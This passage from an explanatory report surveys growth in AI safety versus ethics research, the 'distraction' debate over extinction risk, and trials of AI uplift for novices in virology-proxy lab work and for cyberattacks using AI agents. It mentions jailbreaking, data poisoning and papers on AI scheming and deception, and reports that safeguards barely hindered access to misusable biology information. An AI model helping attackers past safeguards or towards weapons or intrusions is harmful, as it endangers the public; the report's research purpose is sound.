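| 2019 | 9 | 2,692 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,643 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,643 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,950 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,518 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,535 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 11,505 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (two of the three conferences) | 999 | 10,980 | 8.3% |

The share nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024. Papers take months to write and review, so researchers probably began many of the 2024 papers after ChatGPT's release. Researchers have clearly changed what they study, even if their estimates of extinction risk had not changed by late 2023.

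But few of these papers are directly about catastrophe. Almost three quarters deal with interpretability, training models to behave as intended, resistance to deliberately misleading inputs, or red-teaming. Only 55 are about tests for dangerous capabilities, 34 about scheming and deception, and 3 about biological risks. Much of this work would be useful even to people who don't worry about extinction, such as a company that wants its chatbot to follow instructions and resist abuse.

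The growth of safety research does not imply that fairness research shrank. Papers outside the safety class also increased, from 4,950 in 2022 to 10,980 in 2026, and an unknown number of them were about fairness.

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown University project that tracks scientific research, counts far more articles because it looks beyond the leading conferences. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that researchers published about 45,000 English-language articles related to AI safety between 2018 and 2023. Annual output rose 312% over that period, with an especially large increase in 2023, but safety still made up only about 2% of AI research.

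Newer figures from ETO's *AI safety* cover 2019 to 2024. American authors contributed to 11,829 safety articles, or 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 articles altogether. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* puts articles on AI in medicine at nearly 200,000 and says that these are roughly a tenth of all AI research, so safety's share would be a little under 3%. Safety output with American authors rose by 66% over the period, while output with Chinese authors rose by 365%, so arguments about a few American and British organisations cannot explain all of the growth.

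These totals are a poor measure of whether researchers moved from fairness to catastrophe, because ETO defines safety very broadly. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* lists algorithmic fairness and gender bias among the prominent clusters of safety research, so a researcher who switched from studying gender bias to the control of superintelligence would not change the total. The conference count, by contrast, puts fairness in its own category, so a researcher who merely began to describe the same work as safety research could appear to have changed subject.

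The two communities seldom write together, but Roytburg and Miller found them almost equal in size. They classified 44.6% of the 6,442 papers they studied as safety, 45.9% as ethics and 9.5% as a mixture. The field does not seem to have abandoned fairness, though the balance depends partly on their choice of conferences. Two of the twelve, FAccT and AIES, specialise in ethics and supplied about a fifth of the papers. The totals also combine six years, so they cannot show which side was growing faster at the end.

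Roytburg and Miller's keyword lists also split research on misuse between the two fields. "Jailbreaking" and "AI weaponization" count as safety, while "deepfakes" and "disinformation" count as ethics. If many researchers turned to misuse after 2022, some would appear to have joined AI safety and others AI ethics, even though they were all responding to the same tools.

### How separate the two fields are

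Roytburg and Miller report that 83.1% of co-author links join people from the same group. If two equally large groups chose their co-authors at random, about half would, so the figure indicates a real division. They also argue that the few links between the groups are fragile, but their evidence for this is weaker.

Roytburg and Miller drew a network linking any two people who have written a paper together. They traced the shortest route from each safety researcher to each ethics researcher, for example through a co-author of a co-author. The best-connected 1% of authors appeared on 58.0% of these routes. They conclude that communication between the fields relies on a small elite.

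However, they also ran a test that kept every link but assigned the "safety" and "ethics" labels at random. The same 1% of authors then appeared on 52.9% of the routes. For the best-connected 5%, the figures were 88.1% with the real labels and 86.4% with random ones. The differences are statistically significant but small. A few people have many co-authors, so the shortest route between almost any two groups would often pass through them. There is better evidence of separation in the finding that only 16.9% of safety-ethics pairs could reach each other in five steps or fewer, compared with 21.5% when the labels were random.

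In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) examined 3,555 papers to find out whether AI ethics and AI safety researchers who never write together still read and discuss each other's work. The 1,775 ethics papers are the complete output of two conferences, FAccT and AIES, from 2018 onwards. AI safety has no comparable pair of conferences, so the 1,780 safety papers come from an earlier collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. The two sets are nearly the same size because of how the researchers collected them, so their sizes don't indicate the relative size of the fields.

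Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to score how far each paper engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' ideas. From these scores, they classed 95.4% of the papers as "disengagement". Of the remaining 163, 72 presented the two fields' concerns side by side, 59 tried to connect them, and 32 attacked the other field's way of thinking. Such attacks were rare, but they were more than four times as common in ethics papers (1.5%) as in safety papers (0.3%). Three quarters of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers never mentioned the other field.

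Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to deal with the tensions between the fields. Their scores measure only a lack of discussion, which need not be deliberate. A paper on measuring bias in loan decisions, for example, has no particular reason to mention superintelligence. It would help to know how often papers in other neighbouring fields discuss one another. The human check on the scores was also less independent than it could have been. The researchers at first agreed only moderately with the model. Agreement was much higher after they read the model's reasons and changed their own scores where they found those reasons convincing.

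Their results do show the fields getting closer on one subject, malicious use, which they describe as a growing focus in both. For example, ethics papers now cover jailbreaking, in which a user gets around a model's safeguards, and data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the material a model learns from. Both used to be mainly safety topics. Some of the apparent shift from fairness to catastrophe may therefore be a shift in both fields towards misuse.

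### Switchers, newcomers and public voices

The evidence suggests that AI researchers changed what they study more than what they fear. The typical researcher's estimate of the risk of extinction stayed the same between 2022 and 2023, while the letters were making news, and a year later very few researchers named extinction as their greatest worry. But safety's share of conference papers was about eight times as high in 2026 as in 2022, so the change went beyond what a few famous people told reporters.

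Most of the new papers came from outside the established AI safety organisations. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers at the three conferences had a link to an organisation or funder on a list of those known to work on AI safety. In 2026, 150 of 954 did. The search missed some links, an estimated 10% of those to organisations, but that is far too few to explain the difference.

Authors outside those organisations are not necessarily newcomers. Some were probably students writing their first papers, and others were established researchers who changed subject. Others may hardly have changed. From 2020 to 2022, the largest area of safety research was adversarial robustness, which includes work on small alterations to an image that make a program misidentify it. Someone who did that work in 2021 and now looks for prompts that get past a chatbot's safeguards is studying a new kind of system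 but asking much the same question.

There is less evidence that researchers moved from studying fairness to studying catastrophic risk. About half of the repeat authors in Roytburg and Miller's study used keywords from both fields, but this figure does not show which field they worked in first. Someone who went from fairness to safety counts the same as someone who went the other way, or who wrote a single paper about both.

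A study of individual careers could settle much of this. For each person who published on fairness between 2020 and 2022, it would record whether they stayed with fairness, moved to safety, worked on both, or stopped publishing from 2023 to 2026. It would also track people who started in safety, since moves in the two directions might cancel out.

Researchers often change subjects, so the study would also need a comparison from before ChatGPT. Suppose 15% of fairness researchers moved to safety in the three years after ChatGPT's launch. If 12% had done so in the three years before, the launch could explain only about three percentage points. To measure the effect of newcomers, the study would compare the subjects of researchers' first papers from year to year.

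Much of the necessary data already exists. Roytburg and Miller's records link authors to dated papers, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh have published their annotated collection, and the conference count separates fairness from safety. Someone would still have to track each author from year to year and check by hand whether a sample of apparent switchers had changed their research or only their vocabulary.

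Publications cannot show what researchers fear. Measuring that would require surveying the same researchers every year. Respondents should name their greatest worry before seeing any mention of extinction, and only then estimate its probability. Recording who had signed public letters or spoken to journalists would also show whether those people had changed their minds more than their colleagues had.

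## Did attention to catastrophe take attention from present harms?

Safety research grew at the leading conferences without an obvious collapse in fairness research. Many critics outside the universities expected attention to catastrophe to take more away from present harms. In October 2023 Joy Buolamwini, who co-wrote *Gender Shades*, warned that putting hypothetical dangers above existing ones diverts money and legislators' attention from the existing ones. A month later Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that speculation about the future should not crowd out "proximate challenges".

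The distraction hypothesis is the claim that attention to existential risk reduces attention or resources for present harms. A simple trend can't show whether this is true, because the claim is about what would have happened if people had talked less about extinction. Suppose newspapers ran 10 stories a month about biased AI before ChatGPT and 40 a month afterwards. If they would have run 50 without the warnings about extinction, the warnings reduced coverage of bias by 10 stories a month, even though that coverage quadrupled.

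The AI researcher Blake Richards and three co-authors suggested a mechanism in the magazine *Noema* in 2023. People and institutions have limited attention, and they copy one another in deciding where to direct it. But the attention that extinction attracts might come from subjects unrelated to AI, or, as Häggström suggested, it might benefit the whole field. The hypothesis also combines at least four claims:

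- People who hear about extinction worry less about bias, fraud or lost jobs. Experiments can test this.
- Stories about extinction replace stories about present harms. Testing this requires counts of articles over time.
- Donors give less to groups that work on present harms. Grant records would show a decline, though not its cause.
- Legislators neglect present harms. Here the evidence is in the laws they pass or repeal, and in their reasons.

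### Public concern

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi tested the first claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They preregistered their hypotheses before collecting the data.

Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. One group read about AI's existential risks, one about its immediate risks and one about its benefits, each in five headlines with short opening texts. The fourth group read nothing. To keep the quality of the writing similar across topics, they had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of *The New York Times*.

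Participants then rated AI's capability to cause various outcomes, the likelihood of those outcomes within ten years, and how significant their impact would be. The table shows how much the headlines about existential risk changed the average rating. The P-values in brackets are adjusted because testing dozens of hypotheses will produce some apparent effects by chance. By convention, a value below 0.05 counts as statistically significant.

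| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 (below 0.01) | – | +0.25 (0.01) |
| Capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 (below 0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. If anything, they also made people think it was more capable of causing immediate harm, though that effect was clear only in the first study. In the third study, every group considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

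In Study 2, however, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, as the distraction hypothesis predicts. The difference narrowly missed significance after adjustment, and in Study 3 the rating rose slightly. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that Study 3 is compatible with a true effect between about −0.2 and +0.4, which excludes a drop as large as the one in Study 2.

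The two studies also differed in ways that might matter. Half the participants in Study 2 were British, and each participant rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind, whereas everyone in Study 3 rated all the statements. A small distracting effect on this one measure seems possible but unlikely.

The experiments are weaker evidence about the effects of long exposure. Participants read five headlines and answered straight away, while newspaper readers had been seeing such headlines for a year. Even the comparison group had presumably heard of the extinction debate before taking part. The ratings also did not make participants choose between dangers. They could give every danger on the list a high score, which they could not have done with one vote or £100 to divide among them.

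### News coverage

If coverage of extinction risk pushed other harms out of the news, the change should have begun in the spring of 2023. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) is based on 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, published in the six months before and after ChatGPT's launch. Software labelled the sentences about AI with "frames", the kinds of situation that particular words bring to mind. For instance, the verb "warn" implies a speaker and a danger.

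Frames related to danger rose from 1.76% of the total to 2.19%, and the share of articles with at least one rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. The "warning" frame became three times as common. The other changes are modest, but the sites' coverage grew from an average of 132 articles a month before the launch to 842 afterwards. Multiplying these averages by the shares of articles with a danger frame gives about 50 such articles a month before the launch and about 377 afterwards.

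Two people read 400 of the sentences to identify the dangers they described. AI was the source of the danger in about a third of the earlier sentences and about two thirds of the later ones. Ryazanov and colleagues attribute much of the increase to particular abuses, such as email fraud and cheating in exams. The share of sentences about vague or unspecified threats also roughly doubled, to between 28% and 31%.

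The study does not establish that ChatGPT caused either change. The articles it examined also end on 31 May 2023, the day after the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction, so they cover the pause letter and Hinton's departure from Google but almost nothing that followed.

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, covered a longer period, from January 2022 to October 2024. They used a language model to find and sort the harms in 16,312 articles from 27 countries. Harm to society, such as lost jobs or political deception, appeared in 50.6% of articles, and legal problems and violations of rights appeared in 32.9%. The legal and rights category includes discrimination and bias, which appeared in 13.0% of articles. Existential risks appeared in 7.2%.

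Bias thus received nearly twice as much coverage as extinction. The figures are approximate, because the model clearly miscategorized 14.6% of a hand-checked sample. A front-page story also counts the same as a brief item. Because the figures combine almost three years of coverage, they cannot show whether bias's share fell after the letters of 2023.

Environmental harm, another long-standing concern of AI ethics researchers, appeared in only 1.9% of articles. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk more often than left-leaning ones (9.1% against 6.8%) and environmental harm less often (0.7% against 2.4%). Editors who care little about carbon emissions may have ignored them even if no one had been discussing existential risk.

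Opinion pages have fixed space, so they are a good place to check whether one subject is displacing another. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, read 74 opinion pieces about AI from Swedish newspapers. Concrete, near-term risks were central to 31 of them, and hypothetical or existential risks to 11. Both kinds of piece became more common after ChatGPT's launch, but those about near-term risks increased more. None of the politicians or academic computer scientists in the sample wrote mainly about long-term risk.

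The sample is small, and one of the researchers had taken part in the debate by co-writing an article whose title means roughly "Scare stories about AI hide the real problems". A colleague classified that article.

Later studies of newspapers reach similar conclusions, though they differ somewhat on tone. *Disappointment or hype?* (2026) finds that three leading American dailies emphasize everyday uses and current effects over speculative futures. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of three newspapers in which comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons or climate change were common. Journalists can also make such comparisons when writing about something already happening.

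Present harms may also lose their share of AI news to subjects other than extinction. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, had collected press reports of about 19,660 AI incidents and hazards in its monitor by December 2026. It notes that incidents have received more coverage recently but have fallen as a share of all AI news. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (OECD, 2026) sorts the reports into 14 themes and finds that some have grown while others have declined. If stories about bias now make up a smaller share of AI news, the cause could be articles about new products and share prices as much as articles about extinction.

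### Searches, followers and grants

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* describes the hypothesis as a causal chain. Talk of extinction is supposed to affect investment and executives' influence, as *Nature* had alleged, and also to turn companies' public statements towards the future and lead politicians to write laws for machines that do not exist. These effects are then supposed to take attention from present harms. Swoboda and his six co-authors, one of whom works for the Future of Life Institute, find little evidence for any part of the chain, but they accept that some trade-offs exist. For instance, removing biased material from training data might do nothing to prevent a loss of control.

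They rely partly on an analysis of searches, social media and grants from late 2023. Its author disclosed working in AI governance, in a job closer to people concerned with existential risk than to those concerned with present harms.

The analysis used Google searches from January 2022 onwards to estimate whether interest in existential risk changed interest in 14 other topics, people and organisations. The model behind it assumes that general interest in AI affects both existential risk and the other topic, and that existential risk may then have an effect of its own. Once the general interest is accounted for, whatever connection remains counts as that effect. Four of the 14 estimates were distinguishable from zero:

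| Search topic | Estimated change when interest in existential risk rises by one standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Emily Bender | +0.4 standard deviations |
| Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded | +0.3 |
| "AI ethics" | −0.1 |
| Copyright | −0.3 |

The estimates are mixed. Critics of the extinction warnings seem to have gained attention from them, perhaps because journalists wanted someone to give the other side. Bender, Meredith Whittaker and Arvind Narayanan all gained many Twitter followers around the time of the warnings, which also suggests this. But someone who reads a critic's opinion of the pause letter doesn't necessarily learn about biased hiring software. The small negative estimate for "AI ethics" also makes the hypothesis harder to dismiss. The copyright estimate matters less, because most people who search for that term are not thinking about AI.

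The model assumes that nothing else affects both kinds of search, which is almost certainly false. If one witness at a Senate hearing warned of extinction and another described wrongful arrests, people would look up both subjects, and in the model the searches about extinction would appear to cause the searches about wrongful arrests. The author acknowledged that such hidden causes were likely and called the result weak evidence.

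Grant records provide more concrete evidence. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, or about $114,000 a year. In August 2023, after the public letters, it added $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. Ford's grants to DAIR, Gebru's institute, rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms, without giving a timetable.

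These grants rule out an immediate collapse in funding. But they cover only a few well-known groups, and foundations often take months to decide, so staff may have planned some of the 2023 grants before the letters appeared. Renewals are a better test because the Ford grants of August 2023 were due to run out in 2025 and 2026, which gave donors years to change their priorities.

AI safety and AI ethics also had different major funders, so money may not have moved directly from one to the other. Open Philanthropy provided much of the money for AI safety, while the Ford and MacArthur foundations were major supporters of AI ethics. The money Open Philanthropy spent on AI safety would probably not otherwise have gone to the Algorithmic Justice League. It is more plausible that one field displaced the other where a single institution pays for both, such as a government research agency or a university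 department with one post to fill.

### Laws against discrimination

Lawmaking in 2023 and 2024 gives little support to the hypothesis that attention to catastrophe took attention from present harms. Biden's 2023 executive order covered discrimination as well as weapons, and Buolamwini called it comprehensive. That year members of Congress also introduced bipartisan bills on deepfakes, privacy, workers' rights and election interference, although introducing a bill is much easier than passing one. In 2024, Governor Newsom of California signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed the one on catastrophic risk. The Bletchley summit did focus mostly on extreme dangers, but *Examining Popular Arguments* compares it to a climate summit, which can concentrate on global warming without implying that air pollution is unimportant.

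Since then, rules against algorithmic discrimination have weakened. Trump rescinded Biden's order and left discrimination out of his own, and Britain's renamed institute dropped bias from its work. The most detailed evidence of why this happened comes from Colorado.

In 2024 Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI in the United States. Companies that built or used AI for important decisions, such as who gets a job, a home or medical treatment, would have had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The issue was personal for James Coleman, the president of the state senate. He recalled applying for a job as Rashad and hearing nothing, then applying again two weeks later as James and getting it, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026).

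The law never took effect in its original form. On 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, due to come into force in January 2027. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), from a privacy group that supports state regulation, lists what the legislature removed:

- the duty of care against algorithmic discrimination;
- programmes for managing risk, and assessments of a system's impact;
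- reports to the state's attorney general.

Companies must still tell people when an automated system was used in an important decision about them. Someone who is turned down can correct wrong personal information and in some cases ask for a human to reconsider. But many industries are exempt, and individuals cannot sue. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) adds that the new law is narrower because it applies only to technology for making consequential decisions, not to every "high risk" AI system.

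The reported reasons for weakening the law had nothing to do with extinction. Polis had signed the original with reservations and backed an effort by Republicans in Congress to ban state AI regulation for ten years, according to EPIC. Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both versions, told CBS News that he had perhaps been "a little bit ahead" of his time with the first. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to worries about overregulation, also evident in the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws and the European Union's agreement to delay parts of its AI Act.

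The federal government was more hostile. Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado over its AI law in April 2026, and the Justice Department asked to join the case on xAI's side. The department objected to the duty to prevent unintentional "disparate impact", which occurs when a rule that looks neutral has worse results for one group. For example, a hiring program that marks down gaps in employment may reject more mothers than fathers without using anyone's sex. The department argued that this duty and an exemption for discrimination meant to increase diversity both violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Harmeet Dhillon, an assistant attorney general, said the law made companies "infect their products with woke DEI [diversity, equity and inclusion] ideology" (MLex, *US DOJ joins xAI lawsuit challenging Colorado AI law*, 2026).

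The challenge to Colorado's law suggests that officials opposed its rules on algorithmic discrimination rather than overlooking the problem. The administration's wider campaign does not fit the hypothesis well either. *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026) describes a year in which the administration opposed state rules it thought would slow innovation, an objection that also applies to rules on catastrophe. When Trump rescinded Biden's order, he removed both the duty to report on dangerous models and the principle against discrimination.

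Attention to catastrophe could still have done some damage indirectly by distracting groups that might have defended the Colorado law. There is some evidence against this, since EPIC reports that 40 attorneys general and hundreds of public interest organisations objected to the ten-year ban that Polis supported. The 2026 federal order is harder to interpret because it revived government interest in cyberattacks but not in discrimination. This could mean that security displaced fairness, or only that the administration disliked anti-discrimination rules.

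### How to study funders and legislators

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people treat AI systems as if they were human, says that Hoes and Gilardi's result is evidence against a simple effect on individuals but does not settle the effect on institutions' agendas, funding and regulation. It contrasts their experiments with Domínguez Hernández and colleagues' argument that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

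Both could be right. A member of the public can worry equally about bias and extinction, but a committee chair with time for one more hearing before the summer has to choose between them, as does a foundation officer with $5 million left in the budget. Voters may go on caring about bias while their representatives stop working on it, particularly if lobbyists and advisers mostly talk to them about something else.

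A more relevant experiment would ask several hundred foundation staff and legislative aides to divide a fixed budget, or a fixed number of hearings, among a list of problems. Half would first read a briefing on catastrophic AI risk, and the other half a briefing of the same length on a subject unrelated to technology. The list should include problems outside AI, to show whether any extra money for catastrophe came from work on AI fairness or from unrelated problems such as road safety. People may be more generous with imaginary money than with their employer's, so records of real decisions would still be necessary.

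Testing this among donors would require records of every AI grant a large set of foundations has made since about 2018, and of the applications they rejected. If attention to catastrophe took money from work on present harms, foundations that took up catastrophic risk should have rejected groups doing that work more often after the spring of 2023 than foundations that did not. Grant amounts should be adjusted for the size of each foundation's budget, since a poor year on the stock market can reduce grants to everyone.

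Sudden bursts of publicity offer a natural experiment on legislators' attention. Coxon's resignation in September 2026 came on a date no committee had planned for. Researchers could check whether AI discrimination bills already awaiting a hearing were delayed more than bills on unrelated subjects in the same legislature. They would have to separate legislatures whose leaders had already opposed such bills from those whose leaders had supported them. Otherwise they would mistake bills that opponents had blocked for bills that had been forgotten.

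## Does access to generative AI give attackers new abilities?

Britain and the United States have both shifted their AI institutes towards security, which mainly means weapons and cyberattacks. That choice makes most sense if AI lets people carry out attacks they otherwise could not, or carry out many more attacks. The incident counts and company reports on fraud, deepfakes and propaganda mostly show people adding AI to familiar methods. Biological weapons and serious hacking take skills that few people have, so AI could make a bigger difference there. The best evidence on biology comes from experiments with volunteers, while researchers studying hacking can also examine real attacks.

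### Marginal risk and uplift

The marginal risk of a technology depends on what people could already do without it. For example, an open-weight language model can give accurate information about viruses that cause pandemics, but so can public websites. If both give the same information, the model adds little risk, even if its answer looks alarming. Uplift is a similar idea applied to one person. It measures how much more someone can do with an AI system than with other tools such as web search.

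The effects of uplift and wide access multiply, because the expected number of successful attacks equals the number of people who try times each one's chance of success. Suppose 1,000 people a year try to break into a company's network and each has a 1% chance, so about 10 succeed. If AI doubled everyone's chance, about 20 would succeed. If it instead tripled the number of people trying, about 30 would. If it did both, about 60 would succeed. That is an increase of 50, while the two separate increases add up to only 30.

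That calculation treats the newcomers as equally able, and they may not be. If the 2,000 extra people had only a 0.5% chance each, even with AI, the total would be 30 instead of 60. For hacking, counting attempts also makes more sense than counting people, since one person with automated tools can attack thousands of targets.

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and 23 co-authors, including Arvind Narayanan, proposed a six-step way to assess marginal risk and tried it out on two kinds of misuse.

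| Step | Finding software flaws automatically | Making sexual images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| Name the threat | Hackers, small groups or states search for flaws they can exploit | People alter photographs of someone they know or of a public figure |
| Existing risk | Attackers have used automated search tools for years | Photo editors came first, and one chat bot had already made over 100,000 images |
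| Existing defences | Defenders run the same tools, and companies pay people who report flaws | Platforms can remove images, but the software runs on ordinary devices |
| Evidence of added risk | No known case of attackers succeeding with an open-weight model | Unskilled people can now make images of a chosen person, and many have |
| Ease of new defences | Models also help defenders, who can see more of their own systems | Nobody can recall the models, though platforms can act against versions adapted for this purpose |
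| Assumptions | Defenders keep better access to the best tools | Technical fixes for existing models are hard or impossible |

They judged the added risk low for software flaws and considerable for sexual images. In early 2024, then, the clearest case of AI giving ordinary people a harmful new ability was the creation of sexual images, which had little to do with national security.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" reviewed seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and found the analysis incomplete in six. Some described a threat without assessing how large it already was, while others left out the defences against it. These gaps do not make the studies wrong, but they help explain why people could read the same work and disagree about whether open-weight models were dangerous.

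The method's designers acknowledge that it does not weigh a model's risks against its benefits and cannot deal with dangers nobody has thought of. The low rating for software flaws also depended on the assumption that the balance between attackers and defenders would not change dramatically as models improved. By late 2026, there was good reason to recheck that assumption.

### Trials in biology

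The first studies of uplift in biology dealt with planning and finding information. Soice and colleagues published one in 2023, and teams at OpenAI and the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, followed in 2024. The OpenAI and RAND teams tested language models that are now long out of date, and found that they did not significantly improve people's access to the information needed for an attack, compared with the internet alone.

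Laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice and find hard to write down, so someone can know what to do without being able to do it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI can make up for a lack of this knowledge.

The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group could use the internet but not AI. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Both groups first had a four-hour lesson in using language models. Participants then worked alone on five tasks that together served as a proxy for making a virus, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Apart from this lesson,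 they were taught only safety. The assessors did not know who had used AI.

The study's main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

Only nine people finished, which is too few to conclude that AI made people slightly worse. If two more people in the AI group had finished, its rate would have been 7.8% and AI would have appeared to help. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from a large drop in success to a rate more than two and a half times as high. A trial would need roughly 300 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%.

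People with AI did better on less demanding measures. More of them succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider and statistically significant. People with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate stages. After the trial, the researchers combined results from all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI raises success on a typical task of this kind by a factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so the estimate is better treated as a hypothesis to test in the next trial.

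Between the second week and the eighth, participants who had AI came to think it was less helpful, while those who didn't have it became more certain that it would have helped them. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful source.

A second study from the same year, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), seems to contradict the first. It gave novices eight sets of difficult biology problems to solve at a computer. Participants with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The researchers had experts' scores for four of the sets. On three of those, novices with AI outscored the experts, who had used the internet but not AI.

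The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so the comparison is a poor guide to what they could do with more time. The study was also small. Ten people without a scientific background answered the written questions, alternating between working with and without AI, and 47 people with scientific training and programming experience did the coding tasks. Everyone knew whether they had AI, which may have affected how hard they tried, and a few found some of the questions online. Even so, these flaws alone are unlikely to explain an effect of this size.

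| | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 | 57 |
| Setting | A laboratory | A computer |
| Time | Eight weeks | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks |
| Success means | Completing practical work | Giving correct answers or writing working code |
| Main result | 5.2% with AI, 6.6% without | 4.16 times as accurate with AI |
| Models | Mid-2025 | Mostly from the first half of 2025 |

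The two results can both be right, because a good answer is enough to solve a written problem, but in practical work someone still has to carry out the instructions. Suppose that 80% of people with web search eventually find suitable instructions, and that 8% of people with suitable instructions can carry them out, so 6.4% succeed overall. An adviser who gave everyone suitable instructions would raise this only to 8%. The people without AI also had eight weeks, which was plenty of time to find what they needed. A quick answer would be more useful to someone with only a few hours.

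The models also often gave wrong advice on one laboratory task, so people with AI asked for materials sooner but were no more likely to choose the right ones than people without it. Better models might remove that obstacle, and people may also learn to use them better. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often outscored novices using them, so the novices were not getting the most out of the AI.

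Developers have released several generations of models since the summer of 2025, so neither trial shows what the models of December 2026 can do for a novice. The laboratory trial also studied only inexperienced people working alone. The benefit could be larger for a team, or for someone who has laboratory skills but lacks one piece of specialist knowledge. On the other hand, the volunteers had a fully equipped laboratory and materials, which a would-be terrorist would have to obtain without attracting attention.

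Safeguards on the public models did not seem to hinder people. In the computer-based study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty obtaining information that could be misused. Companies have since tightened their filters, so the figure describes the earlier safeguards.

### Cyberattacks in the autumn of 2026

Hackers are already using AI against real targets, though the evidence for this doesn't come from randomised trials. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that advises organisations on defending their computers, described what it had seen in a November 2026 blog post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon, 2026). *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were using tools that security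 professionals had developed to test their clients' defences, in which an AI agent plans and carries out much of the work.

The Centre wrote that the attackers were not exploiting any new kind of weakness, and that the tools gave a typical attacker "no new capability". But it also described the tools as "an uplift in capability". Both descriptions can be true if the tools let attackers do the same things faster and more often. An experienced hacker could always have searched a company's systems for a forgotten access key. An AI agent can do it in minutes, check every other possibility, and move on to the next company for very little money. In terms of the earlier example, these tools raise the number of attempts. They also raise the chance that an attacker finds a weakness before its owner does.

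American agencies have given similar warnings. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reports that the FBI announced on 5 December that hackers had been running AI-enabled campaigns worldwide since at least October, against government, law enforcement and other critical sectors. The FBI did not name the victims or the hackers. In the same week, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools at federal agencies, state and local governments, and companies that run essential services. A month earlier, the FBI had warned about one such tool, which hackers had been using since at least August against banks, hospitals, law firms and many others.

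"Numerous" and "a marked rise" are not counts, and an agency that has just warned everyone about AI-assisted attacks will probably hear about more of them. The warnings also cover only attacks that somebody noticed. Current agents produce a lot of suspicious traffic, so investigators can recognise them fairly easily. A tool that produced less might not appear in the figures at all.

The agencies have not shown that total damage has risen. At the start of November, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that software companies were finding far more flaws than before, but experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, the Centre published its account of the rise since September. Both statements could be true if attackers were still mostly using old, neglected weaknesses rather than the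 newly found ones.

An earlier forecast by the NCSC fits this pattern well. The NCSC predicted that by 2027 AI would almost certainly make attackers better at exploiting known flaws, and so increase attacks on systems whose owners had not installed security fixes. Forecasts of AI misuse have often been vague about timing, but this one gave a date and appears to have been roughly right.

### What the newest models can do alone

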